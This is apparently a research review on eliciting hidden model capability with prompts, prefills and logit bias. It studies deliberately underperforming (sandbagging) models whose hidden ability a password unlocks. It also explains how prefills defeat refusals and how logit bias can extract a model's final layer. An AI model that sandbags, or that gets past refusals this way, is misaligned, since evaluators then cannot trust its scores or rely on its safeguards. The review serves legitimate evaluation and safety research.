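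Cedar's trainers had prepared it to resist prompts, so despite this result, prompts may still expose sandbagging in other models. Early versions had improved sharply with few-shot prompting, so the trainers added solved examples and varied system prompts to the training data, with personas including a pirate and a terse Russian teacher. A model that came to sandbag by accident might not have had this preparation.

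Prompting showed more promise in a trial game with simpler models. One of them, Tarun, had learned to write faulty code from examples by a model told to make subtle mistakes. Calling Tarun a "helpful, harmless and honest language model" in the system prompt reliably raised its programming score and didn't affect the original Llama. The testers discovered this only after the trial. The same sentence raised the science score of Beren, another sandbagging model, by 10 points. This gain was statistically significant but didn't consistently reappear when they repeated the test. They also tried the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Haiku on Beren, which added 2 to 3 points, within the margin of error.

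### What the password proves

Taylor and colleagues knew that Cedar and Oak had hidden abilities because the trainers had given each model a password, a feature of the input that switched the sandbagging off. Cedar's password was a sequence of three meaningless reserved tokens placed before the system prompt. Oak's was a two-space indentation in the system prompt's list of tools. Oak did better with this indentation than with the usual four spaces, which left it underperforming.

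| Model and test | Without password (%) | With password (%) | Original Llama-3.3-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, general reasoning | 75 | 90 | 89 |
| Cedar, programming | 44 | 48 | 48 |
| Cedar, hacking challenges | 31 | 58 | 56 |
| Cedar, science questions | 37 | 45 | 49 |
| Cedar, noughts and crosses | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, hacking challenges | 28 | 41 | 56 |

The rules didn't allow a password to contain any help with the task. The weights and the questions were the same in both conditions, so the extra correct answers had to come from ability the model already had. This makes the password a cleaner intervention than a worked example or an expert's instructions, which may teach the model something. The rules also required a gain of at least 10 points on at least one test, large enough to be statistically significant on 100 questions.

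The password also shows that a failed search through prompts proves little about what a model can do. Three tokens that no tester would have thought to try nearly doubled Cedar's score on the hacking challenges. Llama's vocabulary has about 250 reserved tokens, which gives more than 15 million possible sequences of three, and the testers didn't know that the password had this form. Of the texts anyone tried on Cedar, only the exact password reliably unlocked its ability. Fine-tuning on a single worked example also recovered full performance.

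A score with the password is still only a lower bound on the model's ability. Oak solved 41% of the hacking challenges with its password, while the original model solved 56%, so either the training had damaged some of the ability or the password hadn't released all of it. Much of Oak's failure came in the first steps of a task, and part of what looked like a lack of hacking skill was a failure to write commands the software could read. It often wrote "function" where the software expected "name", and the software rejected the command. The trainers thought that more forgiving software might close the gap with the original model.

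Real sandbagging may not involve a password. A model that decided to underperform by reasoning about its situation might reveal its plan in the reasoning trace, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar. It might instead adapt to each attempt to elicit its ability. Taylor and colleagues warn that ability may be easier to elicit from models with passwords than from models that sandbag through reasoning.

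### Choosing the best of many prompts

Evaluators who want to measure a model's full ability often try many system prompts and report the highest score. This overstates the gain from prompting, even without sandbagging, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

Suppose an evaluator tries sixteen new prompts on the same $n$ questions, and none of them really helps. Compared with the default, each new prompt still changes the result on some share $c$ of the questions, from wrong to right or from right to wrong with equal probability. Each question then contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference in correct answers. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

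$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}$$

With 100 questions and $c$ = 0.25, this is 5 percentage points. The best of the sixteen prompts will beat the default by about 6 points on average, but its expected gain on new questions is zero. (The highest of sixteen independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The relevant standard deviation is $5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.5 points, because half of the variance comes from the default prompt's score, which all sixteen comparisons share.)

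For 78 questions, the same calculation gives about 7 points. If Oak's 8-point gain on the hacking challenges was the best of sixteen single-run results, it would therefore be close to what luck alone produces. Averaging several runs of each prompt would reduce the error that comes from random variation between runs.

A value of 0.25 for $c$ is realistic. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models in up to three rounds, using feedback on which questions each model had answered correctly. They then compared the original prompt with the final one on new questions. Outside MMLU, between 23% and 35% of the results changed. Some of these changes were random, since answers also varied when Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt.

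| Test | Model | Gain on tuning questions (points) | Gain on new questions (points) | New questions whose result changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 23 |
| PUPA (removing private details) | GPT-4o-mini | +13.3 | +10.5 | 26 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 26 |
| IFBench (exact output rules) | GPT-4o-mini | +15.8 | +4.8 | 24 |
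| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | +14.3 | +23.8 | 33 |
| Hearsay (a legal classification) | GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 35 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 27 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 14 |
| MMLU, six subjects | GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.7 | +2.3 | 6 |

Over the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, counting each MMLU subject separately, the average gain was 7.9 points on the tuning questions but 5.2 on new ones, about a third less. Picking the luckiest prompt explains some of the drop, but GPT-5 also received the tuning questions as feedback, so it could fit the prompt to them. In 8 of all 19 runs, the software also kept the last version of the prompt instead of the best one. The test sets were small too, and the 3.3-point loss on AIME is one question out of 30.

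A new prompt can change many answers but barely change the total score, so an evaluator who looks only at totals can miss its effect. On the Hearsay test, GPT-4.1 Mini gained only one correct answer out of 49 with the new prompt, because seven answers became correct and six became wrong.

Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another removes this bias, provided the optimiser never sees the test questions. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately included them, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them. An optimiser that sees the test questions can write hints about particular ones into the prompt, which is the same kind of leak as a prefill that rules out wrong options. *System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning* (2025) used a more demanding check for system prompts meant for general use, testing each on whole tasks not used to optimise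 it and averaging the scores over ten different user prompts.

Even if a capability evaluation is supposed to find the maximum, the best prompt's test score overstates what a malicious user would get from that prompt on new problems, because the score includes the luck that helped it win. Trying several prompts does help a user who can check the answers. On IFBench, GPT-4o-mini satisfied the rules on 17 of 42 questions with the original prompt, 19 with the new one, and 23 with at least one of the two. A user who ran both and kept any answer that passed would therefore succeed 55% of the time, compared with 45% for the better prompt alone. An evaluator who wants to represent such a user should report this combined rate and the number of attempts it is based on.

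The gains that hold up on new questions depend heavily on what the test measures. On MMLU they were about 2 points, smaller than the losses that Hu and colleagues measured from expert personas. They ranged from 5 to 26 points on IFBench and PUPA, where a prompt can spell out the grading criteria. *p1* (2026) found the same contrast with optimised system prompts, which improved scores on IFBench but not on AIME. The strongest current models would probably gain less than the largest of these figures suggest, because they follow instructions more reliably than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. On knowledge and mathematics tests, an evaluator should expect a new system prompt to move the score by a few points in either direction, and shouldn't treat the lack of a larger gain as evidence that the model can't do better.

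## Logit bias: making chosen tokens more or less likely

Logit bias changes only the logits of chosen tokens and, unlike a prefill or a system prompt, gives the model no extra text. Evaluators mostly use it to make a model choose from a fixed set of answers, and researchers have used similar interventions to lengthen or shorten a model's reasoning.

There is very little direct evidence that logit bias raises capability scores. The closest experiments used open models far weaker than today's best, and the gains were small, mixed or due to something other than the bias.

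### How a bias changes the probabilities

If the software adds a bias $b(i)$ to the logit of token $i$, the exponential of that logit grows by a factor of $e^{b(i)}$. With $p(i)$ as the probability before the bias, the softmax then gives

$$p'(i) = \frac{p(i)\,e^{b(i)}}{\sum_j p(j)\,e^{b(j)}}$$

Tokens that the evaluator doesn't list have a bias of 0, so their factor is 1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, allows values from −100 to 100. According to the page, values between −1 and 1 make a token somewhat less or more likely, values near −100 ban it, and values near 100 make the model choose only that token.

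Suppose a model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The four option letters together have a probability of only 5% as the first token, because the model will probably start with a word such as "The". The evaluator gives each letter the same bias:

| First token | No bias (%) | Bias of 5 on each letter (%) | Bias of 100 on each letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 53.2 | 60 |
| B | 1 | 17.7 | 20 |
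| C | 0.5 | 8.9 | 10 |
| D | 0.5 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Anything else | 95 | 11.3 | Practically 0 |

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the letters' combined weight goes from 0.05 to 7.42, while the other tokens' weight stays at 0.95. The letters' share is therefore 7.42 / 8.37, or about 89%. A is still three times as likely as B in every column.

Unequal biases can change how the letters rank. If D received a bias 2 higher than the other letters, it would overtake A, and the evaluator would in effect have picked the answer. How likely the letters become also depends on their starting probabilities. If each letter had started at one in a million, a bias of 5 would have raised it to only about 0.015%.

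The bias also applies to every later token. With a bias of 100 on each answer letter, the model would keep writing letters until it reached the length limit, so an evaluator who forces a choice this way should limit the answer to one token.

### Temperature, structured outputs and banned words

Temperature divides all the logits by the same number, so it never changes their order. If "The" is more likely than "A" at one temperature, it is more likely at all of them, but logit bias can make "A" the more likely of the two.

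Structured outputs force the whole answer to fit a format. At each step, the software can block the tokens that would break the format, so the list of blocked tokens changes as the answer grows, while a logit bias stays the same throughout. A positive bias on the opening curly bracket may get a model to start writing JSON, but it also makes that bracket more likely later, where it doesn't belong. For a single choice between four letters, a format that permits only those letters has the same effect as a very large, equal bias on each letter.

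Logit bias applies to tokens, so banning a word can require banning several of them. A word may have separate tokens for when it is capitalised, written in all capitals or preceded by a space. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, searched each model's vocabulary for tokens containing the words they wanted to ban. The search for "oh" also found "Ohio", so they had to remove such matches by hand.

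Longer words can consist of several tokens. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, give the example of "Alternatively", which is split into three. Their software blocks the third token only when the first two have just appeared. A fixed list of biases would have to ban one of the three tokens everywhere, including in other words that use it.

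The numbers that identify tokens also differ between models. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) gives the answer "A" as token 32 for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, 29,509 for Mistral 7B and 235,280 for Gemma 2. An evaluator who reuses a list of token numbers from another model may bias unrelated tokens without noticing.

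### Forced choice and guessing

Adding the same large bias to every option letter makes every answer readable and makes the model answer questions it would have declined. In the score formula, this raises $P(\text{readable})$ and sometimes $P(\text{attempts})$. It adds no knowledge, because the model's preferred letter doesn't change.

With greedy decoding, this forced choice gives the same answers as first-token scoring, so it has the same weakness. If a model is about to write "The", as Gemma-2-9B was, its ranking of the letters means little. An equal bias on every letter doesn't change that ranking, so it can't fix the problem as a prefill can. A bias can still help after a prefill if the model, like Phi-4, often starts with something other than a letter even then.

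Forced choice can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with four options each, answers 60 correctly and declines the other 40. If the evaluator forces it to answer and it guesses at random, it will get about 10 of the 40 right, and its score will rise from 60 to about 70. (The standard deviation of the number of lucky guesses is $\sqrt{40 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 2.7, so a score of 66 or 74 would not be surprising.)

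The standard correction for guessing removes this gain. If a model gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong on a test with $k$ options per question, the estimated number it knew is

$$K = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

A random guess is wrong $k-1$ times for every time it is right, so $W/(k-1)$ estimates the number of lucky guesses. Here the corrected score is 70 − 30/3 = 60. The correction matters when one score includes forced guesses and the other doesn't. It never changes which of two models is ahead if both answer every question.

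The correction assumes that the model either can answer a question or guesses at random among all the options. If it could rule out two options on each of the 40 questions, it would get about 20 of them right and score 80. The corrected score would be about 73, which is higher than the number of questions it could answer without guessing because it includes some credit for partial knowledge. The correction also fails for a model that deliberately avoids right answers. The Llama model that scored 15.6% when told to underperform would get a corrected score of about −12.5%.

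Models that don't know an answer may also favour a particular letter. Plaud and colleagues asked four open models whether statements were true or false, with A and B as the answers, and then swapped the two letters. The swap changed the probability of the same verdict by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 19.7 for Llama 3.1, but only 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 and 4.0 for Gemma 2. If a model like Mistral is forced to guess, its score may depend on how often the correct answer is A.

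Unequal biases could correct such a preference. *DE-COP* (2024), a method for detecting copyrighted books in training data, similarly adjusted the probabilities of A, B, C and D in open models. It used 30 books that the models had not seen. The models should have had no reason to prefer any letter on these books, but they clearly preferred some. Such a correction could raise $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$ without revealing any answers, provided the evaluator estimates it on separate questions. Biases fitted to the test itself could exploit an answer key in which some letters are correct more often than others. Shuffling the options is simpler and works through any interface.

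### Lengthening the reasoning with "Wait"

A reasoning model ends its trace with a reserved token. If the software blocks that token, the model has to keep reasoning, so logit bias seems like a natural way to control how long it reasons.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. They then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning token when the model reaches a limit. To lengthen it, the software blocks that token and adds "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then recounted and found three after the software added "Wait".

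The best-known result is a rise from 50.0% to 56.7% on the 2024 AIME. The test has only 30 problems, so the model solved 17 instead of 15.

Lengthening combines two interventions. Blocking the token is a strong negative logit bias, while adding "Wait" is a prefill in the middle of the trace. Muennighoff and colleagues separated the two by making the model continue twice, with and without an added word:

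| When the model tried to stop | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500, competition problems (%) | GPQA Diamond, advanced science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Software blocked the token and added nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Software blocked the token and added "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Software blocked the token and added "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Software blocked the token and added "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

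Blocking the token alone didn't help on any of the three tests and lowered two of the scores by more than two points. Scores rose only when words were added, and the gains were small. Adding "Wait" produced one more correct answer on AIME and four more on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The strongest evidence that logit bias can draw out more ability through longer reasoning is therefore evidence about prefilling.

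Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off after about six repetitions, and that blocking the token too often could trap the model in a loop. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, varied the length of reasoning in three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In one test on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens.

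Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gain is partly an illusion. In their simplified mathematical model, extra reasoning makes the answers more varied. If the answers cluster around a wrong value, more variety at first makes more of them correct, but eventually they spread so widely that fewer are. They found that answers became less predictable as traces grew longer, which fits their explanation but doesn't rule out that the model also corrected real mistakes, as it did with "raspberry". They got better results by spending the same number of tokens on several independent attempts and taking the most common answer.

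Adding the word "Wait" may also give a model a hint about whether its answer is correct. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in partial solutions and let a version of the open model OLMo-3 continue them. The model soon wrote "wait" in 73.7% of cases with an error and 25.4% of cases without one. For a model like this, the word often signals a mistake, so an evaluator who added it only after wrong answers would reveal that those answers were wrong. To avoid this, the software should add it under the same rule for every question, as in budget forcing.

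### Shortening the reasoning by banning words

Models can reason well without words like "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs that rewarded models for correct answers. The models almost never wrote "wait" before training. Their accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs they still almost never used the word.

Wang, Feng and colleagues had already tested what happens when a model that relies on such words can't use them. Their method, NoWait, gives a large negative logit to every token linked to 17 words, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "however" and "check". This is a fixed list of biases, so of the experiments on reasoning length it comes closest to testing logit bias alone. The table shows accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in the length of the output in brackets:

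| Model | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 (−30%) | 73.3 → 71.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 68.0 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 90.0 → 96.0 (−28%) | 70.0 → 69.3 (−26%) | 59.3 → 62.7 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 (−13%) | 81.3 → 83.3 (−16%) | 66.7 → 64.4 (−14%) |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, with an average gain of 1.2 points. No change on AIME exceeds one problem out of 30. The reduction in length is much clearer. A likely reason, given in *First Try Matters* (2025), is that when models check their work, they mostly confirm the answer they already have, so the checks use many tokens but barely improve accuracy.

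The ban did more harm in other cases. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about images, dropped from 34.8% to 27.5% on one test. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating other models' traces, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues think that these models depend on the banned words to structure their reasoning. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) also argues against NoWait, saying that a blanket ban can disrupt reasoning. An evaluator who used such a ban to save tokens could therefore badly underestimate some models.

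Yu and colleagues compared banning a list of words in the software with asking the model in the prompt to avoid a similar but longer list. On MMLU-Pro, the larger of their two models, with 7 billion parameters, scored 38.7% by default, 41.5% with the ban and 32.7% with the request. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the smaller model scored 28.0% by default, 28.5% with the ban and 33.1% with the request. On school mathematics, both methods lowered both models' scores.

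Some of the gains Yu and colleagues reported may come from more responses finishing within their 4,096-token limit. The smaller model's default score on MMLU-Pro was only 7.7%, below the 10% or so expected from guessing on ten-option questions, so many of its responses probably ended without a readable answer. Shorter reasoning would then raise $P(\text{readable})$ without making the model any better at the questions. Wang, Feng and colleagues allowed eight times as many tokens, which may be why they saw larger losses in models that had learned from other models' traces.

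### Measuring confidence with one answer per question

Logit bias can also reveal how confident a model is when the interface hides its probabilities. *Single-Query Black-Box Calibration Auditing via Logit Bias* (Plaud et al., first appeared September 2026) uses it to test calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, rather than capability.

The model reads a statement and answers with one letter for true and another for false. A bias of 50 on both letters ensures that it writes one of them, without changing which it prefers. To test whether its confidence in "true" is at least $t$, the evaluator also subtracts $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ from the logit for "true". For a threshold of 80%, this is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. If the model's confidence is 90%, the logit for "true" starts $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, above the logit for "false", so the answer is still "true" after the subtraction.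 At 70% confidence, it starts only about 0.85 above, so the answer changes to "false".

Plaud and colleagues checked this on 4,000 queries to four open models. Every answer was A or B and agreed with the probability that the experimenters could read directly.

A single answer gives only a yes or no about one threshold. The evaluator therefore divides the questions into groups, gives each group its own threshold and asks each question once. The share of answers with a confidence between 60% and 80%, for example, is the share above 60% in one group minus the share above 80% in another. The same subtraction gives the gap between accuracy and confidence in that band:

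$$\hat{\Delta}_m = \frac{1}{n_{m-1}} \sum_{i \in G_{m-1}} (Y_i - a_m)\,Q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{i \in G_m} (Y_i - a_m)\,Q_i$$

Here $G_{m-1}$ and $G_m$ are the groups tested at the band's lower and upper thresholds, and $n_{m-1}$ and $n_m$ are their sizes. $Y_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not, $a_m$ is the middle of the band, and $Q_i$ is 1 if the model's confidence reached the group's threshold. The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values for all the bands.

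Across eight pairings of model and test, the calibration error computed from the full probabilities ranged from 0.060 to 0.346. The logit bias estimates, which used one answer per question, were off by 0.001 to 0.057. In six of the eight pairings, they were more accurate than estimates from the other one-query methods. On MMLU, asking Llama 3.1 to state its confidence in words gave an estimate off by 0.404, compared with 0.012 for logit bias. Methods that search for each hidden probability needed four or five queries per question to do about as well.

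Asking more questions still reduces the error less when the probabilities are hidden. According to Plaud and colleagues' upper bounds, ten times as many questions would cut the squared error by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 4.6 when the evaluator can see the probabilities. The method also works only for questions with two possible answers.

They also used the one-letter answers to choose a temperature that brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. This temperature achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full probabilities. Changing the temperature doesn't change which of the two answers the model prefers, so its accuracy stays the same when it always gives the more likely one.

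### What hosted interfaces permit

All these experiments on reasoning and confidence used open models, whose software the experimenters could change. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits, perhaps because researchers used the setting to recover details of the models' design.

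OpenAI still lists logit bias on its reference page but warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted code that applied logit bias to a version of GPT-5. According to comments in the code, the bias worked only at a temperature of 0 or 1 and with another sampling setting at its default. OpenAI later announced that it would shut down that version in July 2026. Evaluators should therefore test the setting first, for example by banning the token a model usually begins with and checking that it disappears.

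To adjust reasoning length, OpenAI offers a reasoning effort setting, with levels from "none" to "max", and a cap on total tokens. Neither lets an evaluator add "Wait" to the hidden trace. At the limit, budget forcing ends the reasoning and makes the model answer, but OpenAI's cap covers both reasoning and visible text, so a model can run out of tokens before it writes any answer.

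## Why providers offer different settings

Developers can set a system prompt on almost every hosted model, but whether they can use prefilling or logit bias depends on the provider and often on the model. Providers have explained only some of these differences. Their reasons matter to evaluators who want a setting restored. A provider that removed prefilling because few customers needed it could bring it back for a test at little risk, but one that removed it to prevent misuse would first want to know who the evaluators were.

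### Settings in late 2026

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI and models that evaluators run themselves:

| Models | Prefill | System prompt | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 and earlier | Yes, until the model retires | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.6 and later | No | Yes, and on many models also partway through a conversation | No |
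| OpenAI, models that don't reason first, such as GPT-4.1 | Not documented | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | Not documented | Yes, as a "developer message" | Varies by model |
| Open models on the evaluator's own computers | Yes | Yes, if the chat format has a place for one | Yes |

According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, whether the interface accepts a prefill depends only on the model. Anthropic is retiring older models that accept prefills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is already gone from the company's own platforms and Opus 4.5 will follow, which leaves Haiku 4.5 as the only model on its current list that accepts them. Developers can still write earlier assistant messages themselves on every model, so evaluators can use invented turns where they can't use prefills.

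OpenAI doesn't explain on its reference page for developers what happens if the last message is an unfinished one from the assistant. It does describe a setting called predicted outputs, which is easy to mistake for prefilling. The developer supplies text that the answer will probably repeat, such as a file that needs a few changes, and the matching parts of the answer arrive faster. The model doesn't have to follow the supplied text.

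Even within the GPT-5 generation, OpenAI allowed logit bias on the chat variant, which answers without reasoning first, but not on the reasoning versions. OpenAI's reference page doesn't identify the models that exclude logit bias or give a reason for the exclusion.

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors have been more permissive about prefills. In 2025, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot all let developers mark the last assistant message as unfinished so that the model would continue it. Google's position is less clear, because *Thinking Inertia* could not verify that Gemini 3 Flash would continue such a message. Companies that host open models may not support every feature the models allow. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued an unfinished sentence.

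The only notable gap in support for system prompts came in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which accepted only user and assistant messages. OpenAI presented this as a limitation of the beta version. The full o1 model, released that December, accepted developer messages, which do the same job as system prompts. On 28 May 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic began letting developers add a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the original system prompt.

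### Replacement by structured outputs

Anthropic used to promote prefilling, which its older guide called a "powerful technique" and a "unique ability" of Claude's users. But on 5 February 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) announced that the new Claude Opus 4.6 "does not support prefilling assistant messages". A request with a prefill now fails. In June, a user working through a Google service got the error "The conversation must end with a user message", according to *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a thread on a Google developer forum.

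The company gives its reason in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". The timing fits this account, because structured outputs had left their test phase on 29 January, one week before Opus 4.6 appeared. The guide then goes through the old uses and offers a substitute for each:

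| What developers used a prefill for | Anthropic's substitute | What the substitute can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a format such as JSON, or a choice between labels | Structured outputs, or a tool with a list of permitted labels | Set free text at the start of the answer |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt | Guarantee how the answer starts |
| Getting past unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message | Supply an opening in which the model has already agreed |
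| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user's message that quotes the end of the answer | Keep the earlier text in the model's own unfinished turn |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or information supplied through tools | Put the reminder in the model's own words |

The third column is an assessment of the substitutes, although Anthropic itself warns that an instruction in the system prompt doesn't guarantee the opening.

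For multiple-choice tests, the substitutes for prefilling are good enough. Anthropic's documentation illustrates prefilling and a system prompt alternative with a question about the Latin for "ant". With the prefill "The answer is (", Opus 4.5 answered C in one output token. When the system prompt asked for only the letter, Opus 5.5 also answered C but used 32 output tokens because it reasoned first. Evaluators would normally want that reasoning in a capability evaluation, so the extra tokens are a minor drawback.

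The argument is weaker for research. "Most use cases" means most uses by paying developers, who mainly want well-formatted output. An evaluator may use a prefill to find out what a model does after it has made a mistake or begun a task it would normally decline. A better-behaved model doesn't make that experiment unnecessary, and a format restriction can't replace it. The stated reason also explains only why Anthropic could remove prefilling without much harm to most users. Companies often leave little-used features in place, so Anthropic may have had another reason to remove this one.

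Anthropic has also removed one of the closer substitutes for prefilling. Developers could once force Claude to begin with a call to a chosen tool, which fixed the form of the reply much as a prefill did. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists this among the requests that now fail and recommends asking for the tool in the prompt. The guide doesn't explain the removal.

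### Misuse

Anthropic doesn't mention misuse where it explains the end of prefilling, but misuse is an obvious motive to suspect. A refusal usually starts in the first few words. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 98% of the time, and goes on to help in 70% of the cases where it opens helpfully. It then helps 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% of the time. A prefill that supplies the helpful opening could raise this to 70%, if the model treats the words as its own. (It may not, since Opus 4.5 resisted most of the reasoning inserted on ethical questions.)

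Anthropic's list of past uses for prefilling includes getting past unnecessary refusals, which supports the suspicion. The same prefilled opening also works on necessary refusals, and the interface has no way to allow only the first use.

Anthropic still tests for this weakness. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published with the model, compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 did better on most measures of alignment and resisted misuse better overall, but it was slightly more susceptible to prefills and to harmful system prompts. Customers can't prefill either model, so Anthropic must have kept the ability for its own tests. The result shows that newer models don't always resist prefills better, which is an argument for blocking them at the interface.

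However, susceptibility can't be the whole explanation. Sonnet 5 got slightly worse on harmful system prompts too, yet Anthropic kept and extended system prompts, probably because of their commercial value. A company that builds a customer-service assistant needs standing instructions, but it can usually manage without writing the assistant's first words. If so, providers weigh risk against usefulness, and prefilling became easier to give up as the substitutes improved.

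Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has approved or verified, yet it does not allow prefills on them either. If its only worry were misuse by strangers, it would probably exempt these customers. Anthropic may have found it easier to run one interface for everybody, since Fable and Mythos models share the same capabilities.

The argument against removing prefilling for this reason is that other methods remain. Users can still invent earlier turns in which the model appears to have agreed, though *Spilling the Beans* treats this as weaker than a true prefill. People who run open models can prefill as they like. But the most capable closed models could do the most damage if misused, so blocking the easiest method on those models has some value even if determined attackers find another.

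Restricting prefills limits what outside safety researchers can do. *AuditBench* and *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* used prefills, among other tools, to uncover hidden behaviour or knowledge. When only the provider can use prefills on its newest models, outsiders can read that susceptibility rose slightly but can't check by how much or on which requests.

### Leakage of model details

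Logit bias carries a different risk because it can reveal how a provider built its model. Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), using an interface that let users add biases and see the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

In its last step, a language model turns a list $h$ of $d$ internal numbers into one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

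$$z = Wh$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one row per token and $d$ columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but $d$ is usually only a few thousand. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same $d$ columns. If $d$ were 2, all possible lists would lie on one flat plane, and any third list could be built from two others. An outsider who collects enough complete lists can find $d$, the model's hidden size, by counting how many of them are independent. They can also recover $W$ from the same lists, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

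The interface didn't return complete lists, and this is where logit bias came in. The outsider adds a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token $i$ so that it appears among the most likely tokens, next to some reference token $r$. Both log-probabilities contain the same softmax total, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\ln p'(i) - \ln p'(r) = (z_i + B) - z_r$$

If the bias is 20 and the interface returns −0.5 for token $i$ and −3.0 for the reference, the difference is 2.5. Subtracting the bias gives −17.5, so the token's original logit was 17.5 below the reference's. Repeating this for each token gives all the logits, up to a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

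Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which have hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048, for less than $20. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, and OpenAI's users could no longer combine biases and log-probabilities in this way.

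The attack gives providers a good reason to restrict the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities, but a weaker one to remove logit bias altogether. It recovered one layer out of many, which isn't enough to run the model or reproduce its abilities. Without log-probabilities, an outsider has to raise a token's bias step by step until the model outputs it, and a provider could limit the number of attempts.

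A narrower setting might be enough for many tests. If a provider allowed only a single bias value, applied equally to a handful of tokens, evaluators could still force a choice between A, B, C and D, and an outsider would learn little beyond which letter the model preferred. But this would prevent Plaud and colleagues' calibration test, which gives one answer a precisely chosen disadvantage. Their method and the attack both depend on fine control over the gap between two tokens, so a provider can't fully protect its logits and also let outsiders measure a model's confidence in this way.

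Leakage doesn't explain OpenAI's current rules very well, either. Its reference page still lists logit bias and log-probabilities, with up to 20 alternatives for each token. If OpenAI were worried only about leaks, it would have as much reason to refuse logit bias on models that don't reason first as on models that do. OpenAI may care more about protecting its newest designs, but it hasn't said so on that page.

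### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models create a practical problem for both settings. A logit bias applies to the hidden trace as well as the answer, so a bias that forces a choice between option letters would fill the trace with those letters. Customers could also ban the token that ends the reasoning and produce very long outputs. The provider could avoid both problems by applying the bias only after the trace ends, but that takes extra engineering for a feature with few users. These are plausible reasons for refusing logit bias on reasoning models, but they are inferences.

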